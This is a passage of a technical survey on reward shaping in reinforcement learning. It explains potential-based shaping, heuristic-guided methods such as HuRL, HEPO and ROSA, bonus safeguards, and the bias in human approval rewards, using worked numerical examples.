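In 2003, Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has exactly the same effect on Q-learning as starting the value estimates at the potential. Suppose two agents go through the same experiences. The first starts with estimates of zero and receives the shaping reward. The second starts every estimate in state s at Φ(s) and receives only the base reward, so its estimates are initially higher by Φ(s). If that is still true at some later step, the first agent's correction is α times

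r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the second agent's is α times

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′ and can be taken outside the maximum. Both agents change their estimates by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at Φ(s) throughout training. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it can't affect a greedy, ε-greedy or softmax choice, and the two agents behave alike. The result also holds for Sarsa. With a neural network, a designer can't simply set the starting values, so shaping remains a practical way to supply the guess.

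A wrong potential therefore gives the agent wrong initial value estimates, which it must correct through experience. Overestimates tend to correct themselves, because the agent tries the overrated action, gets less than it expected and lowers the estimate. Underestimates can last much longer, because the agent avoids the action. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic values and a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a similar finding that the learning speed of ε-greedy agents depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential.

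A misleading potential can also help at first and hurt later. This happened in Mountain Car when Harutyunyan and colleagues used a deliberately flawed potential, which rose towards the goal on the right although the car first has to back up to the left. All their learners used experience from the same random driving, so the potential couldn't affect exploration. Over the first fifth of training, the learner with the potential averaged 379 steps per trip when tested, against 785 without it. Over the last fifth, it averaged 290, against 185. These figures come from 1,000 runs of 100 episodes. The team tuned each learner separately, and the one with the potential ended up with half the learning rate, which may partly explain why it was slow to correct the error.

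### A wall in front of the goal

Suppose an agent stands in a dead end, with a wall between it and a goal worth 10. The straight-line distance is 2, but the way round takes eight steps and begins with a step back, to distance 3. The potential is minus the straight-line distance, γ is 0.99, there is no other base reward and every estimate starts at zero. The agent's first attempts earn:

- bumping into the wall and staying put: 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02
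- stepping back: 0.99 × (−3) + 2 = −0.97

Bumping into the wall looks better, so the agent does it again. Its estimate for bumping then climbs towards 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, which reinforces the choice. If a random action moves the agent back, stepping forward again earns 1.02, so the agent soon returns to the wall.

This is consistent with the theorem. Every policy collects the same long-run shaping total of 2 from this cell. Bumping into the wall forever earns only that, while going round it also earns 9.32 from the discounted goal reward. But the agent can't learn this until it has reached the goal. By Wiewiora's equivalence, it behaves as if it had started with estimates of −2 in this cell and −3 in the one behind it. Nothing in the base task is worth less than zero, so these are underestimates, a kind of error that persists.

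The table shows how other potentials change the first rewards. The goal itself keeps a potential of zero in every case.

| Potential of other states | Bumping the wall | Stepping back |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the straight-line distance | 0.02 | −0.97 |
| 10 minus the straight-line distance | −0.08 | −1.07 |
| Minus the walking distance | 0.08 | 1.07 |
| 10 minus the walking distance | −0.02 | 0.97 |

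Adding 10 to the potentials turns each bump into a small loss. The agent still prefers bumping to stepping back at first, because adding a constant doesn't change which states rank higher. But its estimate for bumping now falls with every attempt. With a learning rate of 0.1 and only these two actions, stepping back looks better after 14 bumps. Basing the potential on walking distance corrects the ranking, but the designer has to know where the walls are.

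### Distance rewards in practice

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) trained agents that fell into this kind of trap. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, or minus the remaining distance if they hadn't reached it when the episode ended. This reward isn't potential-based, because it depends on where the agent stops. Reaching the goal still earns the most, so the agents failed because of how they searched.

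In a maze of 10 × 10 squares, agents trained with this reward did not reach the goal in any of five runs. They were trained with PPO, a common method that increases the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. The agents settled in a corridor at the top of the maze because reaching the goal required first moving away from it. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze got stuck behind the wall in the same way.

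A distance reward can trap an agent even when the agent never needs to move away from the goal. In another test, the agent moved over a 13 × 13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels. Early in training the agent's choices were nearly random, so most switches added an error, and it learned to stop switching. In a building task in the game *Minecraft*, agents stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes for the same reason. A deep Q-network gradually learned the pixel task when it received the distance reward at every step, so how strongly the reward traps an agent depends partly on the learner and on when it receives the reward.

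A potential-based version would remove the advantage of stopping near the goal. But it would not guide a learner that compares only total episode rewards, because every episode from the same start would receive the same total shaping reward.

Trott and colleagues instead ran attempts in pairs, with the same start and goal, and used each attempt's endpoint as a place for the other to avoid. A failed attempt receives the smaller of zero and

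distance from the other attempt's endpoint − distance from the goal

If both attempts end in the same dead end, each receives the full penalty for its distance from the goal, and an attempt that ends elsewhere can do better. The agent also learns from the attempt that ended nearer the goal only if that attempt succeeded or the two ended close together. Agents trained this way found the goal in all five runs of both mazes. In the hardest U-shaped mazes, success depended heavily on how the designer defined "close together".

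### Shifting the potential by a constant

The table above changed the agent's first impressions by adding a constant to the potential. Müller and Kudenko worked out when this helps. Suppose every estimate starts at Q₀ and every ordinary step has the same base reward r. The first update raises an action's estimate only if

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

They want this to hold for steps to a higher potential, but not for steps to a lower one or for staying put. Bumping into the wall violates the last condition because 0.02 is greater than 0.

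A step cost or a nonzero starting value can break these conditions throughout the environment. With a step cost of 1 and starting values of zero, for instance, a move looks good only if its shaping reward exceeds 1. Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except endings, where

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

This adds b to every ordinary reward. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent then behaves as if its estimates started at Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ), the hint plus the value of wandering forever. At first, therefore, only the hint makes one ordinary move look better than another. The formula doesn't help at the wall, where b is zero because r and Q₀ are both zero. Adding 10 to the potentials there corresponds to b = −0.1.

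Even an ideal potential can fail if the agent's initial value estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to the true value of each state in a 25 × 25 grid, so that every correct move had a shaped reward of zero and every wrong move had a negative one. Agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. Those whose estimates started at zero learned quickly, though their performance took much longer to settle.

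A second grid experiment used the distance to the goal, which was a reliable guide because the grid had no walls. It combined three starting values with several values of the shift b. When only the goal gave a reward, agents did not learn the best policy within 250,000 steps unless b matched the formula. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift was again the best, but some of the five runs learned quickly while others failed completely.

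The failures came from the ends of episodes, where the potential has to be zero. With γ = 0.95, a step reward of −1 and starting values of zero, the formula lowers all other potentials by 20. Ending an episode then earns a shaping reward of about 20, whether the agent has reached the goal or run out of time. Some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time. Raising potentials too far has the opposite effect. If the designer adds 20 instead of 10 in the wall example, the cell next to the goal has a potential of 19, and stepping onto the goal earns 10 − 19 = −9. The best policy is unchanged, but the agent's first success makes the goal look bad. With starting values of zero and no step reward, potentials should therefore stay between zero and the goal's reward.

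Müller and Kudenko also tested shifts with deep Q-networks, whose starting values vary with the network's random weights. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, agents with b at or below zero learned faster than unshaped ones, while those with b above zero failed almost completely. In Mountain Car, where the agent receives −1 per step, agents succeeded reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and did best with b = 1, which cancels that reward. A designer using a network can therefore correct for the step reward without knowing the exact starting values.

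### Small improvements and long plans

Adding a constant to a continuous potential cannot give every small change a shaping reward with the right sign. With positive potentials, an improvement earns a negative reward if it is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. With negative potentials, a decline earns a positive reward if it is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the potential's absolute value. For example, at γ = 0.99, an agent 100 cells from the goal, with a potential of −100, earns 0.01 for stepping one cell further away.

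This limits how many steps a designer can put in a plan. Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, studied potentials that rise by the same amount for each subgoal the agent completes. Going from subgoal k to k + 1 earns a positive reward only if γ is greater than k/(k + 1), so at γ = 0.95 the reward disappears by the twentieth subgoal. Even before that, the agent has less and less time to search. After a new subgoal, it loses a little shaping reward on every step until the next, and its running total stays positive for at most

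log(Φ_old/Φ_new)/log γ − 1 steps

At γ = 0.99, that is about 68 steps after the second subgoal but only 9 after the tenth. If each subgoal doubles the potential instead, the agent always has 68 steps. The designer still has to scale the potentials so that the largest doesn't exceed the reward for the goal.

### Plans that contain mistakes

Some mistakes in a plan can hold an agent back for an entire experiment. In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) trained agents to collect flags in a maze of rooms and carry them to an exit, for a reward of 100 per flag. The potential rose with each completed step of a plan. Some plans included one, two or three flags that didn't exist. The team repeated each 50,000-episode experiment ten times.

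Agents with faulty plans performed worse than those with a correct plan throughout the experiment, and their behaviour hardly changed after the first 5,000 episodes. One wrong step can make much of a plan unusable. If the plan tells the agent to fetch a nonexistent flag first, every later step requires the agent to have that flag already. The agent can never match those steps, so its potential stops rising. *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2013), a shorter paper, reports a similar lasting loss when plans left out flags that did exist.

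When an agent repeatedly failed to find a flag, it searched the room where the flag should have been, removed the flag from the plan if it wasn't there, and computed a new plan. Within a few hundred episodes, agents that corrected their plans this way performed as well as those with a correct plan from the start. The search relied on a simulator that could return the agent to earlier positions, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

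These experiments don't show that a faulty plan is worse than none, because they didn't include an agent without a plan for comparison. Efthymiadis and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Grześ and Kudenko in which a faulty plan was sometimes worse. Müller and colleagues, however, found that shaping with incomplete and incorrect plans could match a method designed for such plans, provided that the potential met the technical requirements, and that their exponential version did better. A faulty plan can therefore still be useful, but policy invariance alone is a poor reason to expect an agent to recover from the plan's mistakes in time.

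### When a hint provably saves experience

A good hint reduces the experience an agent needs by letting it judge actions sooner or ignore part of the environment. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the first benefit using the reward horizon, here the number of decisions before an agent can judge an action. In a deterministic environment with four actions per state, shaping that shortens the horizon from ten decisions to three cuts the number of action sequences to compare from about a million to 64. Laud and DeJong proved that, for a simple learning algorithm, the experience needed grows exponentially with the horizon but doesn't depend on the total number of states.

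Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analysed the second benefit in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. Their hint is an estimate Ṽ of each state's best possible value, with a number β large enough that βṼ is never below the true value, so βṼ is a ceiling for every state. Suppose the best route from a junction goes right and is worth 8, and Ṽ is 5 for the state on the right and 2 for the state on the left. With β = 2, the ceilings are 10 and 4. The agent doesn't know that the best route is worth 8, but the algorithm is designed to keep its estimate for that route at or above the true value, and so above the left ceiling of 4. Once the agent has turned left often enough to learn where the turn leads, it stops going there and never explores the areas beyond. A less accurate hint might need β = 5, which would raise the left ceiling to 10, too high to rule out the left turn.

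Gupta and colleagues proved a bound on the total reward the agent loses while learning. The bound's main term grows with the square root of the product of the number of episodes and the number of states left after this pruning. If the hint rules out half the states and nothing else changes, the agent needs about half as many episodes to bring its average loss per episode down to a given level.

In simulated mazes, the hint helped most when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could then rule out the other half. It helped much less when the agent started at one end and had only one way to go. Hints that required a β of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but much larger values of β slowed learning. These hints were quite favourable because the team made them by multiplying the true values by random factors.

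The proof doesn't apply to potential-based shaping, because Gupta and colleagues' algorithm doesn't add a change in potential to the reward. It uses the hint to cap value estimates and to scale a visit-count bonus. The caps may also make the agent stop exploring the best route if the hint is so low somewhere along it that βṼ falls below the true value.

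## Limiting reliance on a heuristic that may be wrong

Gupta and colleagues' savings depend on a ceiling that never falls below the true value, which a designer often can't guarantee. The heuristic may come from a hurried guess, an inaccurate simulator or someone else's data. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even then, but the agent may use up its training budget correcting the heuristic's errors. Other methods limit how much the agent relies on the heuristic. Most of them evaluate the heuristic against the base reward, so they can't correct errors in the base reward itself. In the cleaning gridworld, correcting such an error took an explicit penalty.

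### Letting the heuristic stand in for the distant future

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the stretch of future that the agent has to learn about from experience. Their method, HuRL, needs a heuristic h that estimates the best return available from each state, and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the ordinary environment and stores its experience.
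2. The program replaces each stored reward r with r + (1 − λ)γh(s′).
3. The learning algorithm trains on these rewards with a discount factor of λγ instead of γ.
4. The program raises λ towards 1.

The target for an action's value is therefore

r + γ[(1 − λ)h(s′) + λV(s′)]

At λ = 0.9, the heuristic supplies a tenth of the estimate of future rewards, and the agent's own value estimate supplies the rest. In effect, the agent learns a task in which each step has a 10% chance of being the last, and if it is, the agent receives the heuristic's value in place of any further rewards.

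The effective horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ), is the number of steps that contribute significantly to a return. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. Setting λ = 0.9 lowers the learner's discount factor to λγ = 0.891 and its horizon to about 9 steps, so it needs much less experience to tell good actions from bad ones.

The drawback is that the best policy for the shortened task may not be the best one for the original task. Cheng and colleagues split a policy's shortfall in the original task into two parts. One part comes from solving the shortened task imperfectly, and training can reduce it. The other part, the bias, comes from solving a different task. Let V*(s) be the best possible value in the original task, W(s) the best possible value in the shortened one, and s₀ the starting state. Then

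bias = V*(s₀) − W(s₀) + [γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)] × average of [h(s′) − W(s′)]

The average is over the states the policy enters, with later ones discounted.

In the earlier example, the designer mistakenly rated the cell next to a goal worth 5 at 8. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, finishing earns 5. Waiting forever earns 0.1 × 0.99 × 8/(1 − 0.891) = 7.266, so the agent waits and earns nothing in the original task. The formula gives a bias of 5 − 7.266 + 9.9 × 0.734 = 5, the full value of the goal.

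At λ = 1, the bias vanishes. The shortened task is then the same as the original, so V* and W are equal. The remaining term is also zero because it has the factor 1 − λ. In this example, the agent finishes the task once λ exceeds about 0.983.

Cheng and colleagues also bound the bias for an imperfect heuristic. Suppose that, after adding the best single constant to h, it is within ε of V* in every state. Then

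bias ≤ [(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)]² × ε

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the bound is 10.9² ≈ 119 times the heuristic's error. The condition allows h to be off by a constant because adding the same number to h everywhere doesn't change which policy is best. But endings count as states with value 0, so a heuristic that is 50 too high everywhere except at endings has an ε of 25, not 0.

This bound is loose. Cheng and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 100. At these settings, the bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.84. At λ = 1 the bound equals ε, although the true bias is zero. An intermediate line of their proof simplifies to a tighter bound, 2γ(1 − λ)ε/(1 − γ), which is zero at λ = 1. The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.99.

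| λ | Effective horizon | Published bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps | ε | 0 |
| 0.98 | 34 steps | 8.9ε | 4.0ε |
| 0.95 | 17 steps | 35ε | 9.9ε |
| 0.9 | 9 steps | 119ε | 20ε |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2,550ε | 99ε |

### Why underestimates are safer with a shortened horizon

Some heuristics do much better than these bounds. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, some action looks at least as good as the heuristic after one step of lookahead:

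max over actions of E[r + γh(s′)] ≥ h(s)

The rating of 8 fails this test because waiting gives 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, which is more than the 5 from finishing. A rating of 4 passes because waiting gives 0.99 × 4 = 3.96, which is less than 5. With a rating of 4, waiting forever in the shortened task is worth 3.63, so the agent finishes.

An improvable heuristic never exceeds W, so the average in the bias formula can't be positive. The bias then depends only on how much the heuristic underestimates the values of the states along the best route. If it underestimates them by at most ε, the bias at γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 is at most 0.91ε, compared with general bounds of 20ε or 119ε.

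The true values of any policy, even a poor one, form an improvable heuristic. But a heuristic that underestimates the true values may not be improvable. For example, if it rates a state at 4 and every state after it at 0, and no move from the first state earns an immediate reward, the heuristic is not improvable, even if the first state is really worth 10.

Cheng and colleagues use a row of ten states to show that how a heuristic's values vary across states matters more than the quality of the policy they come from. They took one heuristic from a short-sighted policy and another from a random policy, which earned less than the short-sighted one from the starting state. At λ = 0.5, the agent found the best policy with the random policy's values but not with the short-sighted policy's. The random policy's values rose and fell along the row as the best policy's values did.

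In simulated robot tasks, HuRL generally learned faster than the same algorithm without a heuristic. For four of the five tasks, Cheng and colleagues created the heuristic by training a network to predict returns, using about 500,000 steps of data from 50 earlier policies. The gain was minor for one robot, and for another HuRL may have settled in a worse local optimum. Using the heuristic as a potential gave worse results than no shaping, possibly because it changed the scale of the rewards.

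The results support the shorter horizon more than the eventual removal of the heuristic. Cheng and colleagues tried 120 random settings of the λ schedule, and in three of the five tasks the schedule they chose kept λ practically constant, at 0.5, 0.95 or 0.99, so the bias could not vanish in those runs. The experiments also did not confirm the advantage of low estimates. A heuristic that gave unfamiliar states low values did no better overall than the ordinary one, though it did not meet the formal condition. Cheng and colleagues also caution that a bad heuristic can slow learning, and they leave adjusting λ automatically to later work.

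### Requiring better results on the base reward

Many designers have a heuristic reward rather than an estimate of each state's value. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) replaces the usual tuning of that reward's coefficient with a comparison between two policies.

Let J(π) be a policy's expected return from the base reward and H(π) its expected return from the heuristic reward. The method, called HEPO, trains a reference policy π_H on the heuristic reward alone. Alongside it, HEPO trains a main policy π to

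maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

To enforce the constraint, the program gives the main policy a reward of (1 + α)r + h at each step, where h is now the heuristic reward. The multiplier α, which never falls below zero, rises when the main policy earns less base reward than the reference policy and falls when it earns more. For example, if one action earns only a base reward of 1 and another earns only a heuristic reward of 3, the agent prefers the second until α exceeds 2.

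Each policy collects half the experience and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more data than ordinary training. It does need memory for a second policy, which Lee and colleagues consider an obstacle for large language models.

Across 29 simulated robot tasks whose benchmarks came with carefully engineered heuristic rewards, HEPO had an average 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the heuristic alone. The other methods tested, including HuRL and a fixed mixture of the task and heuristic rewards, didn't improve on that policy.

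A second test used rewards of uneven quality. Twelve graduate students with varying experience each wrote a heuristic reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. They had little time, and two gave the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Half the students refined their rewards by training with HEPO and half with PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one method. Lee and colleagues then trained agents with each reward. HEPO scored significantly higher than PPO trained on the heuristic alone for 9 of the 12 rewards.

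The next table gives the average score of the middle half of the runs across all twelve rewards. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches PPO trained on the benchmark's own heuristic reward.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| HEPO | 0.94 |
| PPO on the heuristic reward alone | 0.44 |
| HuRL | 0.00 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 |

The two zeros are weak evidence against those methods. The experiment covers only one task, and Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward for a single step as the potential and as HuRL's h, although both methods work best with an estimate of the whole future return. The experiment does show that a designer can't simply use a hand-written reward in either method.

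HEPO's constraint protects the agent only if the reference policy does reasonably well. In the corridor with a bonus of 1 for each forward step, a policy trained on the bonus alone loops forever and earns no base reward. Any main policy then satisfies the constraint. At γ = 0.99, looping earns a combined return of 49.75 and finishing earns 11, so looping is the best solution to HEPO's optimization problem. The method is therefore better suited to a heuristic that produces mediocre behaviour than to one that creates a loop that keeps earning bonuses.

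A related method from 2022, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, uses a policy trained on the base reward alone as its reference. This would rule out the loop in the corridor, where the agent can easily learn to finish. But on hard tasks such a policy may learn almost nothing, which makes the constraint easy to satisfy. When Lee and colleagues used this reference in HEPO, performance dropped notably and sometimes fell below that of a policy trained on the heuristic alone. There is no proof that HEPO converges to the best policy.

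### Learning how much weight to give each hint

A heuristic may be right in some states and wrong in others, so a single coefficient can't always separate the good advice from the bad. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give the shaping reward f a separate weight z for each state and action:

r + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

The program learns z by alternating between two problems. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy under the weighted reward. At the upper level, the program changes the weights in the direction that should raise the policy's base return. To do this, it estimates how a small change in the weights would alter the policy. The team's three versions make this estimate differently. The first gives the policy the weights as an input, so that it responds to them directly. The second traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy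 update, and the third traces it through all earlier updates as well.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on an agent that balances a pole for up to 200 steps. With a helpful shaping reward, the average weight in two versions rose from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8. They then penalised the agent whenever it reduced the pole's tilt. Agents kept dropping the pole when they received this penalty directly or through Harutyunyan and colleagues' conversion into a potential. With learned weights, one version eventually balanced the pole for about 130 steps and the other two for about 180. Their weights had become negative, which turned the penalty into a reward for reducing the tilt.

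A single learned weight worked better than separate weights when the shaping reward helped everywhere or hurt everywhere, but separate weights did better when the reward helped while the pole leaned right and hurt while it leaned left. A designer who suspects only that the whole heuristic is too strong, or has the wrong sign, can therefore start with one weight.

With a perfect search, this method would always find an optimal policy for the base reward, since it could set every weight to zero. In practice it follows gradients and may stop at a local optimum. The method also learns the weights only from differences in base return. If the agent never reaches the goal, every attempt earns the same return and the weights stay at their starting value of 1, so the agent relies fully on the heuristic when it has the least evidence for it. The pole task avoids this problem because the agent loses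 a point for every fall. Bahrpeyma notes that estimating how the weights affect learning adds another level of optimisation, and cites later work that learns the whole reward function in this way.

ROSA, a method by Mguni and colleagues, replaces the supplied heuristic with a second learning agent, the Shaper, which constructs the shaping rewards while the first agent, the Controller, learns the task. At each step the Shaper can choose a number, and the Controller receives that number minus 1/γ times the previous one. If the Shaper chooses 2, 3 and then 0 at γ = 0.99, the Controller receives 2, 0.98 and −3.03, which add up to zero after discounting. The Shaper can therefore affect learning without changing which policies are best.

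The Shaper's objective includes the Controller's rewards and a bonus when the Controller visits unfamiliar states. The Shaper receives a penalty each time it switches shaping on, so it learns to use shaping only where the benefit outweighs the penalty. In one maze with an easy exit worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1, agents went to the easy exit at first but later switched to the harder one. In another maze, a novelty bonus drew an ordinary agent into a large area with no reward, while the Shaper learned to ignore that area.

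Mguni and colleagues prove that the Controller eventually does no worse than it would without shaping, but they don't say how much training this takes. Their convergence proof covers simpler value estimates than the neural networks in their experiments. ROSA also worked well only when the switching cost was between about 0.01 and 0.1, so users have to tune this cost instead of designing a heuristic.

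### Advice that experience can overrule

The agent can also use the heuristic as a prediction, without changing the reward. In *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, Golowich and Moitra (2021) present a version of Q-learning that receives a prediction of the best policy's Q-value for every state and action. The algorithm learns faster if the predictions are good and still has a worst-case guarantee if they are arbitrary.

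With a single state, the problem reduces to choosing among levers with different average payouts. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit for each lever's average, based on the pulls so far. If a prediction lies outside these limits, the algorithm moves it to the nearest limit. It then pulls the lever with the highest corrected prediction. An overrated lever soon loses its advantage because each pull tightens its limits.

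Underrating the best lever is more dangerous because, if every other prediction is correct, the agent will pull the second-best lever forever and never discover the mistake. The algorithm therefore spends a share ρ of its time exploring before it relies on the predictions. When there are many states, it makes this decision separately for each one.

Golowich and Moitra measure performance by regret, the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with always following the best policy. Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and the agent takes T steps in all. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove two bounds:

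- for any predictions: √(SATH¹⁰/ρ)
- for good predictions: √(ρSATH¹⁰) + √(NTH⁵)

Predictions are good in this sense if they never underestimate the value of the best action in any state. N is the number of misleading predictions, mainly those that put a worse action's value at or above the best action's true value. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the worst-case bound by ten and divides the first term of the other bound by ten.

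In both bounds, regret grows only with the square root of T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero even when the predictions are useless. But the constants are so large that, with 100 state-action pairs and episodes of 10 steps, the worst-case bound exceeds the total reward available until the agent has taken more than a trillion steps. Golowich and Moitra didn't try to reduce the dependence on H. Their proof also requires a table of values, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

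HuRL is safer when the heuristic underestimates values, whereas this algorithm, like ordinary Q-learning, corrects overestimates more easily. HuRL includes the heuristic in the reward, so the agent keeps favoring an overrated state until λ rises.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* describes how to obtain high estimates from records that may be misleading because they omit something the demonstrator reacted to. In its example of a walking robot, the best possible return is 5.5 when the robot is stable and 5.0 when it isn't. Standard estimates from a poor demonstrator's records are −42 when stable and −23 when not, so a potential based on them would penalise the robot for becoming stable.

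The remedy is to weight an action's average recorded return by the share of visits in which the demonstrator chose it, and to assume the highest possible return for the remaining visits. Suppose the demonstrator chose an action on 60% of visits, with an average return of 4, and the highest possible return is 10. The upper estimate is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. With several sets of records, the designer can take the lowest upper estimate for each state. These estimates serve as a potential for a learner that explores optimistically. They give little guidance about actions the demonstrator rarely chose, because the upper estimates for those actions are all close to the maximum.

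### Bonuses with a limited total

A simpler safeguard is to let the agent collect each bonus only once per episode, as Pleines and colleagues did for map squares. With n bonuses worth at most b each, the heuristic adds at most nb to the return. In the corridor, if only the first forward step earns a bonus, looping forever earns 0.99 and finishing at once still earns 11. The agent needs a record of which bonuses it has collected, or the same move will seem to earn different rewards at random.

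One-time bonuses still affect which policies the agent prefers. A side room with 30 items worth 0.5 each can earn the agent almost 15, more than a goal worth 10. Smaller bonuses may still lead it to take a detour before it finishes. Bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if they total less than the difference in base return between that policy and every worse one.

Designers can also gradually reduce a bonus during training. Li and Xiang (2023), in *Vanishing Bias Heuristic-guided Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a heuristic to help a simulated lunar lander find its first successes and then reduced it, so that later learning depended on the base reward. They reported promising results, but only in this game.

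A fading bonus affects preferences until it reaches zero, though a particular loop may stop being the best policy sooner. If the designer multiplies the corridor's forward bonus by c, looping has a return of 49.75c and finishing has a return of 10 + c. At γ = 0.99, looping remains the best policy until c falls below about 0.21. By then the agent may have practised looping for most of its training. It will change its behaviour only if it still explores enough to discover that finishing is now better. A replay buffer may also contain rewards from before the change.

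*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives one-time bonuses and later subtracts them. Its agent follows instructions in a grid world, such as "put the red ball next to the blue box". The agent earns a bonus b for completing simpler instructions that seem relevant, such as "go to the red ball", but only once per instruction in each episode. One classifier recognises when the agent has completed a simple instruction. Another learns during training which simple instructions tend to accompany success.

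When an attempt succeeds, the program subtracts all the bonuses given during that attempt at the last step, as in Forbes and colleagues' method. It does not subtract them when an attempt fails. Doing so would give a stronger guarantee, but Mirchandani and colleagues decided against it because every failed attempt would then have a return of zero, and the agent would lose the incentive to complete parts of the task.

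Since failures keep their bonuses, b has to be small enough that a failure can't earn more than a success. For an episode limit of H steps, a reward r_H for succeeding on the last step and n simple instructions, it is sufficient that

b < γᴴr_H/n

One of their tasks had a limit of 128 steps, 36 simple instructions and a reward that fell from 20 to 2 as time ran out. At γ = 0.99, b would have to be below about 0.015. If the designer knew that the best policy needs at most 20 steps and that only ten simple instructions are possible in a given episode, the bound on b would rise to about 1.4, allowing a much stronger hint.

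The argument is based on single episodes, so it depends on the best policy succeeding reliably. If success depends heavily on luck, a policy that always fails but collects bonuses worth 0.5 per episode can have a higher average return than one that earns 2 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing otherwise.

In most of the six environments Mirchandani and colleagues tested, the agent needed less experience to learn than one trained without reward shaping. The bonuses didn't help where the simple instructions were about as hard as the full task, and helped only slightly where there were more than 1.5 million different instructions. Each result comes from three training runs. The method also needed 15,000 pairs of positive and negative examples for each simple instruction, which may outweigh the experience it saves.

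### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Guarantee | Main conditions | Main cost | Changes preferences between policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened horizon (HuRL) | Bias at most [(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)]²ε, and zero at λ = 1 | Heuristic within ε of the best values after adding a constant | Tuning λ | Yes, until λ reaches 1 |
| Constraint (HEPO) | At least as much base return as the heuristic policy, if training satisfies the constraint | A reference policy that does reasonably well; no proof of convergence | A second policy | Yes |
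| Learned weights | A best policy for the base reward, if the search is perfect | Base rewards that differ between attempts | A second level of optimisation | Yes, while weights are not zero |
| Learned shaping (ROSA) | Best policies unchanged; eventually no worse than without shaping | Both agents converge | A second learning agent and tuning its switching cost | No |
| Q-learning with advice | Average loss shrinks to zero even with bad advice | A table of values; faster learning requires that advice not underrate the best action | Extra exploration; very large constants | No |
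| One-time bonuses | Total bonus at most nb | The agent can tell which bonuses it has collected | Choosing a safe size | Yes, by up to nb |
| Fading bonuses | Base preferences return when the bonus reaches zero | The agent is still exploring by then | Choosing a schedule | Yes, until the bonus is zero |
| Bonuses repaid after success (ELLA) | Successes keep their base return, and no failure outranks a success by the best policy | Small bonuses; a best policy that succeeds reliably | Many labelled examples | Yes, for policies that sometimes fail |

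## Using people's approval as reward

A person watching an agent can supply the heuristic live, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. This requires no programming, and the trainer can respond to mistakes the designer didn't foresee. But if approval is treated like any other reward, the agent can earn praise for a good step, undo the step and earn the praise again. People also tend to praise more than they punish, so some loop of actions is likely to have a positive total reward.

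### Trainers praise more than they punish

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot used Q-learning, and the trainers could send it a reward between −1 and 1 at any time. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most trainers already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still performing badly, so its improvement can't fully explain the high percentage. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on punishment because it had no visible effect.

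Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same bias elsewhere. They report that 16 of 18 trainers in Thomaz and Breazeal's work gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training. They also checked 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive the car in Mountain Car. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines per game gave more positive than negative reward.

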